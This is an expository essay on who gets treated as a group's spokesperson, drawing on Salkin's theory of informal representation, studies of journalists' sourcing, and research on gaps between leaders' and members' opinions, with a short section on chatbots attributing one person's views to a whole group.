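Anyone can claim to speak for Catholics, but the claim has no effect if nobody listens. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, makes the listeners central. She defines an informal political representative as a person or organisation that speaks or acts for a group on matters of public concern, although no systematic procedure elected or selected them. They acquire the role when, and because, an audience treats them as having it. Salkin calls this audience conferral and lists four acts that bring it about:

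- Ascription: the audience treats the person's statements or actions as the group's own.
- Credibility conferral: it treats the person as a credible source on the group's values, interests or preferences.
- Testimonial reliance: it relies on what the person tells it when trying to work out what members want.
- Invitation: it asks the person to stand in for the group where members' interests are at stake.

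An audience needn't do all four, and it needn't realise that it is appointing anyone.

Salkin's main historical case is Booker T. Washington, the Black educator who led the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama. In 1895 he addressed Black and white Southerners at an exposition in Atlanta. He called agitation for social equality "the extremest folly" and pledged his race's patient help to white Southerners, though Black Americans had not voted on this offer.

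*Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin 2021) describes how audiences treated Booker T. Washington as a spokesman for Black Americans. Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced him as "a representative of Negro enterprise and Negro civilization". Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft later sought his advice on race relations, a clear case of testimonial reliance. Washington told the crowd that he was conveying the sentiment of the masses of his race. On Salkin's account, this claim didn't make him their representative, though it may have encouraged the audience to treat him as one.

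Salkin also counts W. E. B. Du Bois, one of Washington's sharpest critics, among those who made Washington a spokesman, because Du Bois wrote in 1903 that Washington was "the one recognized spokesman of his ten million fellows". This seems doubtful, since Salkin says elsewhere that a person can acknowledge that others have chosen a spokesman without sharing their choice, and Du Bois may have been doing only that. The distinction matters to anyone who reports on a group, because writing "Black Americans, as Washington explains, want patience" treats Washington as their spokesman, while writing "many politicians treat Washington as the voice of Black Americans" only reports that others do.

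Conferral lets a representative influence what the audience believes, but Salkin holds that only a representative whom the group has authorised can make concessions on its behalf. If she is right, Washington's pledge could shape what white Southerners expected of Black Americans without obliging any Black American to keep it.

The role of representative is also limited to a particular audience and setting. When friends at dinner ask a churchgoer what the rest of the congregation thinks, the churchgoer becomes its representative only for those friends.

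Salkin doesn't draw a sharp line between these cases and elected office. Representation is more formal the more it has of four features:

- a systematic way of authorising representatives, such as elections
- a clearly defined membership, such as the citizens of a legislative district
- systematic ways of holding representatives to account, such as impeachment
- written rules for the relationship between representatives and represented, such as an organisation's bylaws.

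The four tend to occur together, but not always. Evangelicals, for example, have no agreed membership, so they couldn't elect a spokesperson even if they all wanted one.

A Catholic bishop is a formal representative of the Church, but at most an informal one of the Catholics in his diocese. The pope appoints him, his diocese has fixed borders, his superiors can remove him, and he must follow canon law. These features make his role look formal, but Salkin adds that in formal representation the people represented choose their representative, directly or indirectly. Lay Catholics have no vote on their bishop, so he doesn't meet this condition for them.

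### Representatives who never agreed

Because the audience chooses who speaks for a group, people can acquire the role without wanting it or even knowing they have it. Salkin (2021) calls this conscription in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*. The American writer Ta-Nehisi Coates objected when critics and interviewers treated him as the spokesman for Black America. He said he wanted people to consider his writing, "but I didn't ask for a crown".

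Salkin imagines Ambor, one of the few Black students at an elite American university. When a seminar turns to the experience of growing up Black in the United States, her 14 white classmates all look at her, though they know she grew up in Jamaica and only recently arrived. Salkin argues that Ambor has nevertheless become a representative of Black American students for that class, because her words will now affect what her classmates think of them. Her classmates were wrong to put her in this position, but on Salkin's account that does not change whether she is a representative.

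Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, object that Salkin's theory gives audiences too much power. They discuss a United Nations forest programme in Uganda, for which charities had to consult local communities. The charities divided people into categories such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers, and invited "representatives" whom nobody had given a mandate. Townsend and Lupin argue that the communities in such cases haven't spoken. They think someone speaks for a group only if the group authorises them, they intend to speak for it, and the audience recognises this. They worry that Salkin's theory would vindicate officials who obtain a community's consent by talking only to people willing to give it.

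Salkin can answer that she is describing who has influence, not who deserves it, and that her theory denies unauthorised representatives the power to make concessions. Both sides would probably condemn the Ugandan consultation and disagree only about whether to call the bricklayer a representative. The stricter definition suits cases where a speaker's words bind the group, such as consent to a forestry project. A description of what Catholics think about contraception doesn't bind anyone, but it can mislead many people, and Salkin's definition better identifies whose words can do so.

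Townsend and Lupin also distinguish speaking *for* a group from speaking *as* a member of it. A Catholic who explains why she uses the pill, for example, can speak as a Catholic without committing other Catholics to her reasons. Listeners don't always respect the difference. An Aboriginal civil servant in Australia told the researcher Elizabeth Ganter that colleagues treated his opinions as the Indigenous perspective. He kept telling them to go and ask Aboriginal people, but eventually resorted to giving them a blank face.

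### When an audience may treat someone as a spokesperson

Salkin puts the responsibility for avoiding such cases on the audience. An audience may treat someone as speaking for a group in a given context only if it has concluded that:

- it is reasonable to believe that the person has the knowledge needed to speak for the group in that context
- the person is willing to do so
- the person has the group's authorisation, or would have it
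- there is no presumption against treating the person this way, or there is good enough reason to set it aside.

The last condition is the least obvious. People in a dominant group often assume that any member of a minority can answer for all the others, as Ambor's classmates did. Where people are likely to assume this, Salkin thinks the audience should presume that the person does *not* speak for the group and look for strong reasons to think otherwise.

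Two variations on Ambor's case show how demanding the test is. If she were president of the university's Black Student Association, she would probably know a lot about other Black students' views and would have shown some willingness to represent them. But she would be authorised by the association's members, who may be a minority of the Black students on campus. If she instead wrote a well-researched newspaper column about Black students, her classmates would have reason to trust her knowledge but little evidence that other Black students wanted her to speak for them, unless many had publicly endorsed the column.

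A bishop has strong standing to say what the Church teaches about contraception, because he knows the doctrine and the Church has authorised him to teach it as part of his job. He has much less standing to say what Catholics in his diocese think about it. He hears mainly from people who come to church, and those who use contraception may prefer not to tell him. Few of them would choose him to describe their views.

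A self-appointed campaigner is sure to be willing to speak for a group, but may not meet any of the other conditions for doing so. Suppose a woman founds an association to change the Church's teaching and receives thousands of supportive letters. She will know a lot about Catholics who want change, but the letters are a poor guide to what other Catholics think, because people who disagree with her have less reason to write. Her association's members may well have authorised her to speak for them. If so, an audience could treat her as their voice, which is a much smaller claim than treating her as the voice of American Catholics.

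A celebrity may belong to a group without having volunteered to speak for it, knowing what its other members think, or having their authorisation. An actor who grew up Catholic and agreed to an interview about his new film has not volunteered to explain Catholic opinion on the pill. He knows about his own upbringing, and his fans, most of whom may not be Catholic, can't authorise him to speak for people who are. There is also a strong presumption against treating a Muslim footballer in a mostly non-Muslim country as a spokesman for Muslims, since an interviewer may ask him only because he is the best-known Muslim available. His account of his own faith may still be well worth quoting.

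Salkin accepts that her conditions are hard to meet. The third is especially difficult because an audience has to guess whether a group *would* authorise someone it has never had the chance to choose. A pollster could help by asking members whether a given person speaks for them. Without such evidence, an audience may be too quick to assume that the group would authorise someone who sounds sensible to the audience.

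A strict reading of the test would leave many groups with no acceptable spokesperson. Salkin doesn't want that, since she thinks informal representatives can do a great deal for people whom elected politicians ignore. But the test limits only whom an audience may treat as the group's voice, so the audience is still free to listen to anyone.

### Whether a spokesperson must be a member

A simpler rule is that only members may speak for a group. The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff considers the case for this rule in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about the lives of Native Canadian women in the first person, as if she were one of them. Alcoff recounts that at a 1988 book fair in Montreal, a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed.

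Alcoff doesn't rule out outsiders speaking for a group, but she recommends four habits: being suspicious of the urge to speak, considering how one's social position affects what the words mean, taking responsibility for what one says, and examining its effects once other people hear it.

One reason against the simpler rule is that speaking can be dangerous for members. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin gives the example of undocumented immigrants in the United States, who risk deportation if they identify themselves. Her other exceptions include settings that exclude members, audiences that won't believe them, and groups that ask an outsider to speak. She also names Kim Kardashian, the television celebrity, as an informal representative of prisoners, who have difficulty reaching the press themselves.

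The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, gives a qualified yes to her own question. She thinks it most worthwhile for members to represent a group in four situations:

- The group has reason to mistrust outsiders, so that it communicates better with one of its own.
- Its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that members haven't yet worked out or fully expressed what they want.
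- Other people have questioned whether members of the group are fit to govern.
- Past discrimination has weakened the group's attachment to the political system.

Only the first two reasons bear much on describing a group accurately. The others support having members of the group in office even if an outsider would report the group's opinions equally well. Salkin replies more generally that many such arguments were designed for legislatures and fit informal representatives less well. A legislator must vote on questions that nobody foresaw at the election, and shared experience may help her guess what her constituents would want. Someone a reporter quotes about contraception is usually answering a familiar question, and there may be better evidence of what the group thinks. Mansbridge's argument is stronger for a new issue that nobody has surveyed yet.

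It is reasonable to say that members of a group usually know more about its perspective than outsiders do. Some people make the stronger claim that nobody can understand a group's perspective without having lived it. Salkin points out that this would defeat the purpose of having a spokesperson, because outsiders couldn't understand the spokesperson either. But members may know only part of their group. The political theorist Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who might speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

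Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* that the members of a group who reach influential places often got there through advantages that the rest of the group lacks. A freelance journalist called Helen once offered him a story that she felt she shouldn't write because she wasn't Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is a philosophy professor who didn't grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. American immigration law had favoured skilled workers such as his parents, and their success helped him get into advanced classes at school, then higher education, and eventually the conversation with Helen. He writes that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, the two of them probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

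Táíwò concedes that deferring to an unusually wealthy or educated member of a group is often better than what came before, when nobody in the room belonged to the group. Such a person may also hold typical opinions. Finding out whether a Black professor's views on policing differ from those of poorer Black Americans takes evidence beyond his salary. But an audience that chooses spokespeople by membership can't tell which of their views differ from the group's.

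Táíwò would prefer to change who is in the room. His example is Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that the city's contaminated tap water was safe. Residents worked with scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits and exposed the contamination. Nobody had to decide which resident was the authentic voice of Flint. For opinions, the closest equivalent is to ask a good sample of the group's members what they think.

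### When a chatbot names the spokesperson

Salkin's examples all involve human audiences, so applying her theory to language models is an inference. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Catholics reject contraception because, as Janet Smith argues, it damages marriage. The chatbot has relied on Smith's testimony and ascribed her view to Catholics. These are two of the four acts that confer the role of speaking for a group.

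It is debatable whether a model can be an audience. Salkin's 2021 article on conscription requires an audience to believe sincerely, or at least take for granted, that the person represents the group, and many people doubt that models believe anything. A model can more easily meet the condition in her later account, which depends on how an audience treats the person and doesn't require the audience to have the concept of a representative.

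If a model still doesn't qualify, its users do. The model would then resemble a newspaper in one of Salkin's historical cases. In January 1956, during the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, the mayor wanted to avoid negotiating with Martin Luther King Jr., the boycott's acknowledged spokesman, so he met three little-known Black ministers instead and announced a settlement. The *Montgomery Advertiser* reported that "prominent Negro ministers" had agreed to it, and news agencies spread the story. Salkin argues that the mayor only pretended to regard the three as representatives, but made others more likely to see them that way. A chatbot that presents Smith as the voice of Catholics can have the same effect on its users without pretending or intending anything.

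Salkin warns audiences against accepting someone as a spokesperson merely because another audience does, since this repeats the other audience's mistakes and keeps new voices out. Language models are especially prone to this because they learn from text in which other people have already chosen their spokespeople, and they may pass on the same few names to millions of users.

The group would also find it hard to object. Du Bois could read Washington's speech and answer it in print, but most of what a chatbot says about Catholics appears in private conversations that neither Smith nor other Catholics will see, so it could repeatedly use Smith as a spokesman without Smith knowing.

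Salkin derives an audience's duties from its power to appoint representatives. Blaming a model for neglecting these duties makes little sense, so the responsibility seems to fall on the company that trains it. The company can't ask every person its model might quote for permission, but it can train the model to write that Smith, a philosopher who defends the Church's teaching, thinks contraception damages marriage. The user would still learn her argument and would have less reason to assume that other Catholics share it.

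## How journalists choose whom to quote for a group

Journalists chose spokespeople for groups long before chatbots did, and language models learn partly from news stories. A reporter with a six o'clock deadline for a story about Catholics and contraception can't survey a representative sample of Catholics. She phones a few people, and their words stand for Catholic opinion in the published story. Whom she quotes depends mostly on practical matters, such as who answers the phone, and only loosely on how well those people represent other Catholics.

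### Who gets the call

The American sociologist Herbert Gans watched journalists make these choices at CBS, NBC, *Newsweek* and *Time* in the 1960s and 1970s. As Reese explains in *Managing the symbolic arena*, Gans traced the content of the news to the routines of the whole organisation, rather than to individual editors or publishers as earlier researchers had. *Deciding What's News* (1979) describes how those routines led reporters to keep returning to the same few kinds of people.

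Journalists first have to be able to reach a source. Gans lists four things that help: a reason to want publicity, power, the ability to supply usable information, and geographic and social closeness to journalists. A bishop with a press officer does well on all four, while a Catholic who quietly uses the pill has no reason to contact a reporter and probably wouldn't know how.

Reporters who needed ordinary people often began by asking their friends for names, so they found people of roughly their own class. For working-class or poor interviewees, they called churches or local branches of middle-class voluntary organisations, which supplied the people they knew best, often "upwardly mobile joiners". In 1968, when *Newsweek* wanted short biographies of college graduates, its reporters asked the alumni offices of nearby colleges, which sent the names of successful alumni. The editor noticed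 this and ordered a second round of interviews, but an editor who knew few graduates might have printed the first batch.

Being already known also helps a source get quoted. Journalists return to people who have given them good material before, and they take ideas from other news outlets because a colleague has already judged those stories suitable. One interview can therefore lead to many more. Editors eventually tire of some familiar sources, though they couldn't stay bored with the president for long. *Newsweek*'s top editors hung up a map of an imaginary island to which they "banished", usually for a year, people who had appeared too often. Gans thinks this kind of boredom helps explain why Black militants and leaders of the poor were newsworthy only briefly in the 1960s.

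Next, the person has to be quotable. Television reporters wanted interviewees who could make a point briefly, preferably with some drama, and in standard middle-class English. A Catholic who needs five minutes to explain mixed feelings about contraception is a poor interviewee by this standard, even if most Catholics feel the same way.

Finally, reporters often want someone who disagrees with the person they have just quoted. Two opponents make a livelier story and protect the reporter from a charge of bias. An obvious pair on contraception would be Janet Smith, the philosopher who defends the Church's teaching, and Charles Curran, the priest who dissented from it. Reporters can easily leave out people who hold neither view strongly. At demonstrations against the Vietnam War, Gans saw television reporters seek out unusual participants, such as people carrying the flag of the communist-led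 National Liberation Front, and avoid rank-and-file protesters. He also spent a day at a civil-rights march with a respected magazine reporter who had come to capture the mood but never spoke to an ordinary marcher.

In 1967, enlisted men supplied 13% of the quotations in *Newsweek*'s Vietnam stories, while generals and other commissioned officers supplied half. The military made enlisted men hard to interview. Enlisted men were generally less optimistic about the war than officers, so a reader who wanted to know what American soldiers thought of it would have learned mainly the officers' views.

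A campaigner can also exploit a reporter's haste. Gans found that reporters new to a subject sometimes printed hopeful guesses as fact, such as an organisation's estimate of its own membership. This could make the founder of a small association of Catholics look like the leader of a large one.

Journalists still draw on some people far more than others, even though sources can now build an audience online without a reporter's help. Every five years, volunteers for the Global Media Monitoring Project in many countries code a single day's news. In 2025, the project found that women made up 26% of the people in the news, up from 17% in 1995.

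### Officials and the range of debate

Government officials best meet these tests. Gans reports that the political scientist Leon Sigal analysed 2,850 stories in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and found that public officials were the source of 78% of them. In *Bureaucratic Objectives and Tactical Uses of the Press* (1973), Sigal describes most of this news as passing routinely from government information offices to the reporters assigned to cover them.

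Another study found that governments made up 55% of the sources in front-page stories. People linked to a group made up 24%, six times the share of private persons (4%). Boland (1998) reproduces these results in *Introduction to US Politics* from a book by the political scientist Doris Graber.

In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of British alarm over "mugging" in the early 1970s, the British cultural theorist Stuart Hall and his colleagues called police chiefs, judges and politicians the "primary definers" of the issue. They argued that reporters go to these officials first because deadlines are short and the rules of impartiality favour accredited sources. The officials' first account then sets the terms of the argument, and anyone who disagrees has to answer it. If a bishop opens a story by calling contraception a test of loyalty to the Church, the next Catholic the reporter phones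 will probably have to talk about loyalty, even if she thinks of contraception as a medical matter.

The media researcher Philip Schlesinger objected that this theory treats officials as if they all agreed. They often compete to define an issue, and outsiders sometimes win. Lance Bennett, an American political scientist, built his own theory around disagreement among officials. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), he proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range that prominent officials express. Critics outside government get a respectful hearing while powerful officials are making similar criticisms, and lose it when those officials stop.

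Bennett tested this on *The New York Times*' coverage of US funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Two coders read index summaries of 2,148 news articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986 and recorded each opinion about the policy. The news articles contained 889 opinions, of which 604 (68%) came from parts of the US government and 139 (16%) from Americans outside it. Opposition to the policy averaged nearly 60% in Harris polls, but the news articles referred to polls only 30 times.

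For most of this period the House of Representatives resisted military aid to the contras. In spring 1986 the White House and its allies accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism, and the House gave in. In the weeks before the vote, congressional opponents' share of all opinions in the news fell to 5%, from an average of 19% in the period before. Opposition also fell on the newspaper's opinion pages, although a stable majority of the public opposed the policy.

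Bennett divided the coverage into 17 periods and compared opposition in Congress with opposition on the opinion pages. The correlation was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on how he measured opinion-page opposition (1 would mean the two rose and fell in perfect proportion). This is strong for a single case, but 17 periods is few, and editors and members of Congress could have been reacting to the same events. Bennett's conversation with Tom Brokaw, then NBC's main news anchor, suggests indexing was at least part of the explanation. When Bennett complained that the networks had dropped El Salvador, Brokaw asked what they were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

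Other researchers have found limits to the theory. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis* examined coverage of an American crisis with Libya and found that journalists seemed to seek out foreign sources to contradict the dominant American position. *Unamerican Views* uses an international comparison to argue that the theory doesn't apply well outside the United States.

Bennett was writing about governments, so applying indexing to a church or a profession is a plausible guess. If every American bishop upholds the ban on contraception, a religion reporter may see no dispute to cover and leave out the many Catholics who ignore the ban. If two bishops question it, those Catholics become relevant to the story.

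### Whether extreme politicians get more coverage

A reporter who wants a Republican or Democratic view can choose among hundreds of members of Congress. Michael Wagner and Mike Gruszczynski checked whether the most liberal and most conservative members get more than their share of news coverage. They examined 242,030 articles in *The New York Times* from 1993 to 2013 and 1,680 segments of the NBC and CBS evening news from 2012 and 2013.

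According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, the *Times* gave the most extreme House members more than three times as much coverage as moderates. The two broadcasters also favoured extreme House members, and far-right Republicans generally got more coverage than far-left Democrats.

The evidence on senators is less clear. According to the summary, the *Times* gave the most extreme senators more than twice the coverage of moderates, but Wagner and Gruszczynski report in their abstract that extremity was generally unrelated to a senator's chance of coverage. NBC and CBS mentioned moderate and extreme senators at about the same rate. Senators may have less need to stand out than House members because there are only 100 of them, compared with 435 in the House.

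In *46,218 news transcripts show ideologically extreme politicians get more airtime* (Nieman Lab, 2021), Jeremy Padgett, Johanna Dunaway and Joshua Darr examine which House members spoke on air. They used transcripts from three cable networks (Fox News, CNN and MSNBC) and three broadcast networks (ABC, CBS and NBC) between 2005 and 2013. They ranked members with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure that places legislators on a left–right scale by their votes, and divided them into five equal groups. The two groups at the ends of the scale got airtime most often. This pattern was strongest on the far right, and cable networks were more likely than broadcasters to feature extreme members.

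These results don't show that producers prefer extreme views, because members who hold such views may try harder to get on television. Nieman Lab mentions Madison Cawthorn, a newly elected Republican who told colleagues that he had built his staff around communications instead of legislation. Senior members, such as party leaders and committee chairs, also get a lot of coverage. *Covering the Median Voter in Congress* (2013) found that members at the House's ideological midpoint got no extra coverage for being there, although their votes can decide a close result.

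Voters may picture each party as its loudest members. *Extreme Recall* (Sood and Weitzel, 2024) provides some evidence about this from surveys that asked 344 Americans in 2013 and 730 in January 2024 which politicians came to mind when they thought of each party. In 2024, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Barack Obama made up 44% of the answers. Politicians with 10% more mentions on television news had about 2% more mentions in the survey, but television may not be the cause, because becoming president increases both.

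The evidence on extremity was mixed. In 2013, the Democrats people named were on average clearly less extreme than Democrats in Congress, while the Republicans they named were about as extreme as Republicans in Congress. People's picture of a party may therefore be distorted mainly because they think of so few of its members, most of whom have held or sought the presidency.

### Climate scientists and their critics

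Reporters who look for disagreement have a problem when a group mostly agrees. Surveys and reviews of published work suggest that only a few percent of climate researchers doubt that humans are changing the climate. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared how often the media named people on each side.

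The researchers chose the 386 scientists whose climate papers had the most citations and 386 "contrarians", people who publicly reject the scientific consensus. They drew the contrarians from speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute (an American think tank), a contrarian report's lead authors, and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. They then counted mentions of all 772 people in about 100,000 English-language media articles. They repeated the count for the 224 contrarians who had published at least one climate paper and the 224 most-cited scientists.

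| | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 386 on each side, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 on each side, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 on each side, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 on each side, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The top row gives the study's best-known result, that contrarians appeared in 49% more articles. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the groups. DeSmog profiles people because they are active in public debate, while a scientist can collect thousands of citations without speaking to a reporter. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) accept in *Addendum* that a comparison of media visibility alone would be circular, and explain that they wanted to compare visibility with scientific standing. They also counted every mention of a name, so an article debunking a contrarian counted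 the same as one quoting him with approval.

The second row, which covers thirty established outlets, including major newspapers, is more informative about journalism. These outlets named the two sides almost equally often. A reader who treated the names as a sample of expert opinion would think that experts were evenly split. Petersen and colleagues suggest that reporters were trying to be balanced, a habit that some broadcasters' rules now discourage on settled questions. The count exaggerates the problem because it leaves out every climate scientist below the top 386. When the researchers compared only people with scientific publications, the established outlets named the climate scientists 38% more often than the other side.

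Outside the 30 mainstream outlets, contrarians appeared in 57% more articles than scientists. Many of the other outlets were blogs and small news sites without an established newspaper's checks. Coverage also varied widely within each side. Half of the contrarians appeared in 22 articles or fewer, while the best known appeared in more than a thousand.

### Who gets to describe Muslims

In a 2012 article, the American sociologist Christopher Bail studied coverage of Muslims in a similar way. He used plagiarism-detection software to compare 1,084 press releases about Muslims from 120 civil society organisations with 50,407 newspaper articles and television transcripts from 2001 to 2008. He treated close matches in wording as evidence that an organisation had influenced the coverage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most of the organisations put out messages favourable to Muslims, but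 a small number of anti-Muslim fringe organisations dominated the coverage. Bail attributes this to the fringe organisations' displays of fear and anger.

In his 2015 book *Terrified*, Bail adds that emotion affected which statements by Muslim organisations reached the public. The organisations repeatedly condemned terrorism in a measured tone, and journalists mostly ignored these condemnations. Their angrier statements about discrimination got more attention. An American who followed the news could easily have concluded that Muslim leaders cared about prejudice and had little to say about terrorism, even though each report was accurate.

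Bail's method misses influence that leaves no shared wording, such as influence through a telephone interview. Many of the organisations also weren't Muslim and didn't claim to speak for Muslims, so his results are mainly about who described Muslims to everybody else. Who describes them still matters to Muslims, who make up only about 1% of Americans, because most of the audience has few Muslim acquaintances to ask.

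### What a few quotations do to readers

A reporter can include a good poll and still mislead readers with the people she quotes. People tend to judge how common an opinion is from the individuals they read or hear about, even when the same report gives the actual figure. The communication researchers Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius studied this effect, which they called exemplification.

In experiments Brosius and Anke Bathelt published in 1994, participants listened to invented radio reports. Each report stated what most people thought about an issue and included short interviews. The interviewees agreed with the majority in some versions and disagreed in others. When participants estimated what most people thought, their answers followed the interviewees' views much more closely than the stated majority view.

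A likely reason is that a person with a voice and a story is easier to remember than a percentage. Listeners may also reasonably assume that the reporter picked typical people, though Gans's observations suggest that reporters often don't.

Suppose a story reports that 80% of Catholics accept contraception, then quotes one who does and one who doesn't. If readers respond as Brosius and Bathelt's listeners did, many will remember Catholics as about evenly divided, even if the reporter only meant to explain each side's reasons. Quoting four supporters for each opponent would convey the proportions better, but few stories have room for five interviews.

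Interviewing passers-by instead of officials and campaigners can still skew an audience's view of public opinion. Journalists call these interviews vox pops, from the Latin for "voice of the people". The Belgian researcher Kathleen Beckers showed people television news items in which the interviewees' opinions varied, and found that viewers' estimates of public opinion moved towards the opinions the interviewees expressed.

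Vox pops are a poor guide to public opinion because nobody has drawn a sample. A crew that films on a shopping street on a Tuesday afternoon will miss most people who are at work. Some people it approaches will refuse, and an editor will keep only the three or four clearest clips. A crew that films outside a church after Mass will get Catholics, but mostly observant ones. These interviews can be more misleading than a quotation from a bishop, because viewers know a bishop holds an office but may take the woman outside the church for an average Catholic.

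### When officials and experts are the right people to quote

There are good reasons to quote people in authority. The reporters Gans studied trusted officials partly because officials have too much to lose if they are caught in an open lie. Officials' statements are also on the record, so other people can check them. Elected officials answer to voters, which some scholars cite to defend giving them so much space in the news. Experts are worth quoting because they know more about the subject. A much-cited climate scientist, for example, is a better source on whether humans are warming the planet than a random sample of the public.

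These arguments are strongest for questions about what an institution has decided or what the evidence shows. A spokesman for the bishops is the right person to ask about Catholic teaching, and anyone can check his answer against *Humanae Vitae*. The climate study also suggests that relying less on authority doesn't automatically make coverage more representative, since contrarians had their biggest advantage outside the established outlets.

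Verifiability is a weak defence of quoting officials, because a reporter can prove that an official said something without showing that it is true. One magazine writer told Gans that "we don't deal in facts but in attributed opinions." Duck of Minerva's *Government's Little Helper* discusses *When the Press Fails*, a book Bennett worked on. It argues that reporters' dependence on officials led them to neglect considerable evidence against the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Few senior people in government were willing to question the administration publicly, so reporters had few officials to quote expressing doubts.

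Bennett points out that voters can hardly hold officials accountable for mistakes if the news gives no sign that anything is wrong. He thinks it is generally reasonable for journalists to give officials a privileged voice, except when official debate leaves out a stable majority opinion or when officials may have acted improperly. In those cases, he wants journalists to give more prominence to polls, opposition groups and independent analysts.

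The first exception fits Catholics and contraception well. Most American Catholics have disagreed with the Church's teaching against it for decades, and they can't vote out a bishop who upholds that teaching. A reporter who wants to know what these Catholics think could consult a pollster as easily as a bishop.

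## How far leaders' views differ from members' views

Quoting a bishop on what Catholics think misleads readers only if bishops and other Catholics disagree. The leader–member gap is the difference between leaders' and members' opinions on the same question. If 30% of a union's officers and 55% of its members support a tariff, the gap is 25 points. Some gaps are close to zero, and leaders can support a position more or less than their members do, so knowing how much a leader's opinion reveals about the group requires evidence from both.

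### Measuring the gap

Before comparing leaders' views with members' views, researchers need to ask both groups the same question. A bishop who calls contraception a sin may still agree with a parishioner that it should be legal.

Surveys of leaders and members also need to take place at about the same time. Hartig, Cerda and Kallo (2026), in *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal*, report that 41% of Republicans supported legal abortion in 2024 and 36% in January 2026. Someone who compared a 2024 survey of Republican officials with the 2026 survey of Republican voters could find a five-point gap even if the two groups held the same views in both years.

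Leaders tend to be older and better educated than members, and in many groups a larger share of them are men. To find out whether holding office is itself associated with different opinions, researchers compare leaders with members of similar age, education and sex.

An invented charity illustrates how education can make leaders' views differ from members'. Its members are about as educated as American adults overall, but most of its officers have degrees. At each level of education, members support legal abortion at the rates Mitchell (2026) reports in *Public Opinion on Abortion*, a Pew Research Center fact sheet.

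| Education | Members who support legal abortion | Share of all members | Share of all officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 54% | 38% | 5% |
| Some college | 61% | 27% | 15% |
| College degree | 65% | 35% | 80% |

Multiplying each rate by the share of members at that level and adding the results gives 60% support among members. Suppose 70% of the officers support legal abortion, which makes the raw gap 10 points. The adjusted gap compares the officers with a membership that has the officers' education:

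adjusted gap = L − (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃)

L is the officers' support, each w is the share of officers at one level of education, and each m is members' support at that level. The part in brackets comes to 64%, so the adjusted gap is 6 points, and education accounts for the other 4 points.

Adjusting for demographic differences between officers and members can also widen the gap between their views. Mitchell reports that 64% of women and 55% of men support legal abortion. If three-quarters of the officers are men, reweighting the members to match would lower their support by about two points, moving it further from the officers' level. Adjusting for sex and education together requires data on members' support within each combination, such as men with degrees, or a statistical model that estimates it.

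Small samples of leaders also make the gap harder to measure. If the 70% came from a random sample of 200 officers in a much larger organisation, its margin of error would be about 6 points, and chance could explain most or all of the adjusted gap.

The adjusted gap helps explain why leaders and members differ, but the raw gap is what matters for describing the members. A chatbot that reported the officers' 70% as the members' view would be wrong by 10 points, whatever the cause of the gap.

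### How much of the gap comes from background

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined how far elites, such as politicians and senior officials, differ from the public. He pooled 162 comparisons from experiments run on both groups and analysed 12 rounds of foreign-policy surveys covering 43 years.

He concluded that political scientists "overstate the magnitude of elite-public gaps in decision-making", according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020). He also found that many gaps in attitudes came from differences in who the elites were, not from their expertise. Marginal Revolution rephrased this to say that elites argue from their class and demographic biases. That goes further than the abstract, where the word "many" leaves open the possibility that expertise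 explains some gaps.

The experiments measured how people's choices changed when a researcher altered a detail of a scenario. Two groups can react equally to a change even if they started with different opinions. If a new fact raises support for a war from 20% to 30% among officials and from 50% to 60% among voters, both groups have moved 10 points but are still 30 points apart. The experimental results are therefore weak evidence that leaders and members hold similar opinions. The surveys are more direct evidence, but they cover foreign policy, and the public may differ from an organisation's members.

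Comparing averages can also miss a difference between leaders' and members' views. If half of a group's leaders are far to the left and half are far to the right, their average view may match the average of a moderate membership, even though hardly any leader resembles a typical member. Joseph Bafumi and Michael Herron found in 2010 that members of Congress tended to be more extreme than the voters they represented.

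### Whether leaders know what members think

A leader who disagrees with the members could still describe their views accurately. A bishop might say that contraception is wrong and that most Catholics in his diocese use it anyway. This helps a reporter or a chatbot only if he knows what those Catholics think.

In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, asking them to estimate support in their districts for policies on nine issues. They compared these guesses with estimates of actual district opinion, calculated from large national surveys and the makeup of each district.

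Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies. Good Authority, a political science website, quotes an early version of the research, which found that conservative politicians overestimated that support by more than 20 percentage points and liberals by several. In an evenly split district, a conservative politician who was off by that much would think that more than 70% of voters took the conservative side. A follow-up survey found no sign that campaigns or elections corrected these mistakes.

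In a 2017 version of the paper, Broockman and Skovron attributed much of the overestimate of conservative support to Republicans. Democrats underestimated that support on one issue, religious exemptions from birth control policy, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Elite Misperceptions*.

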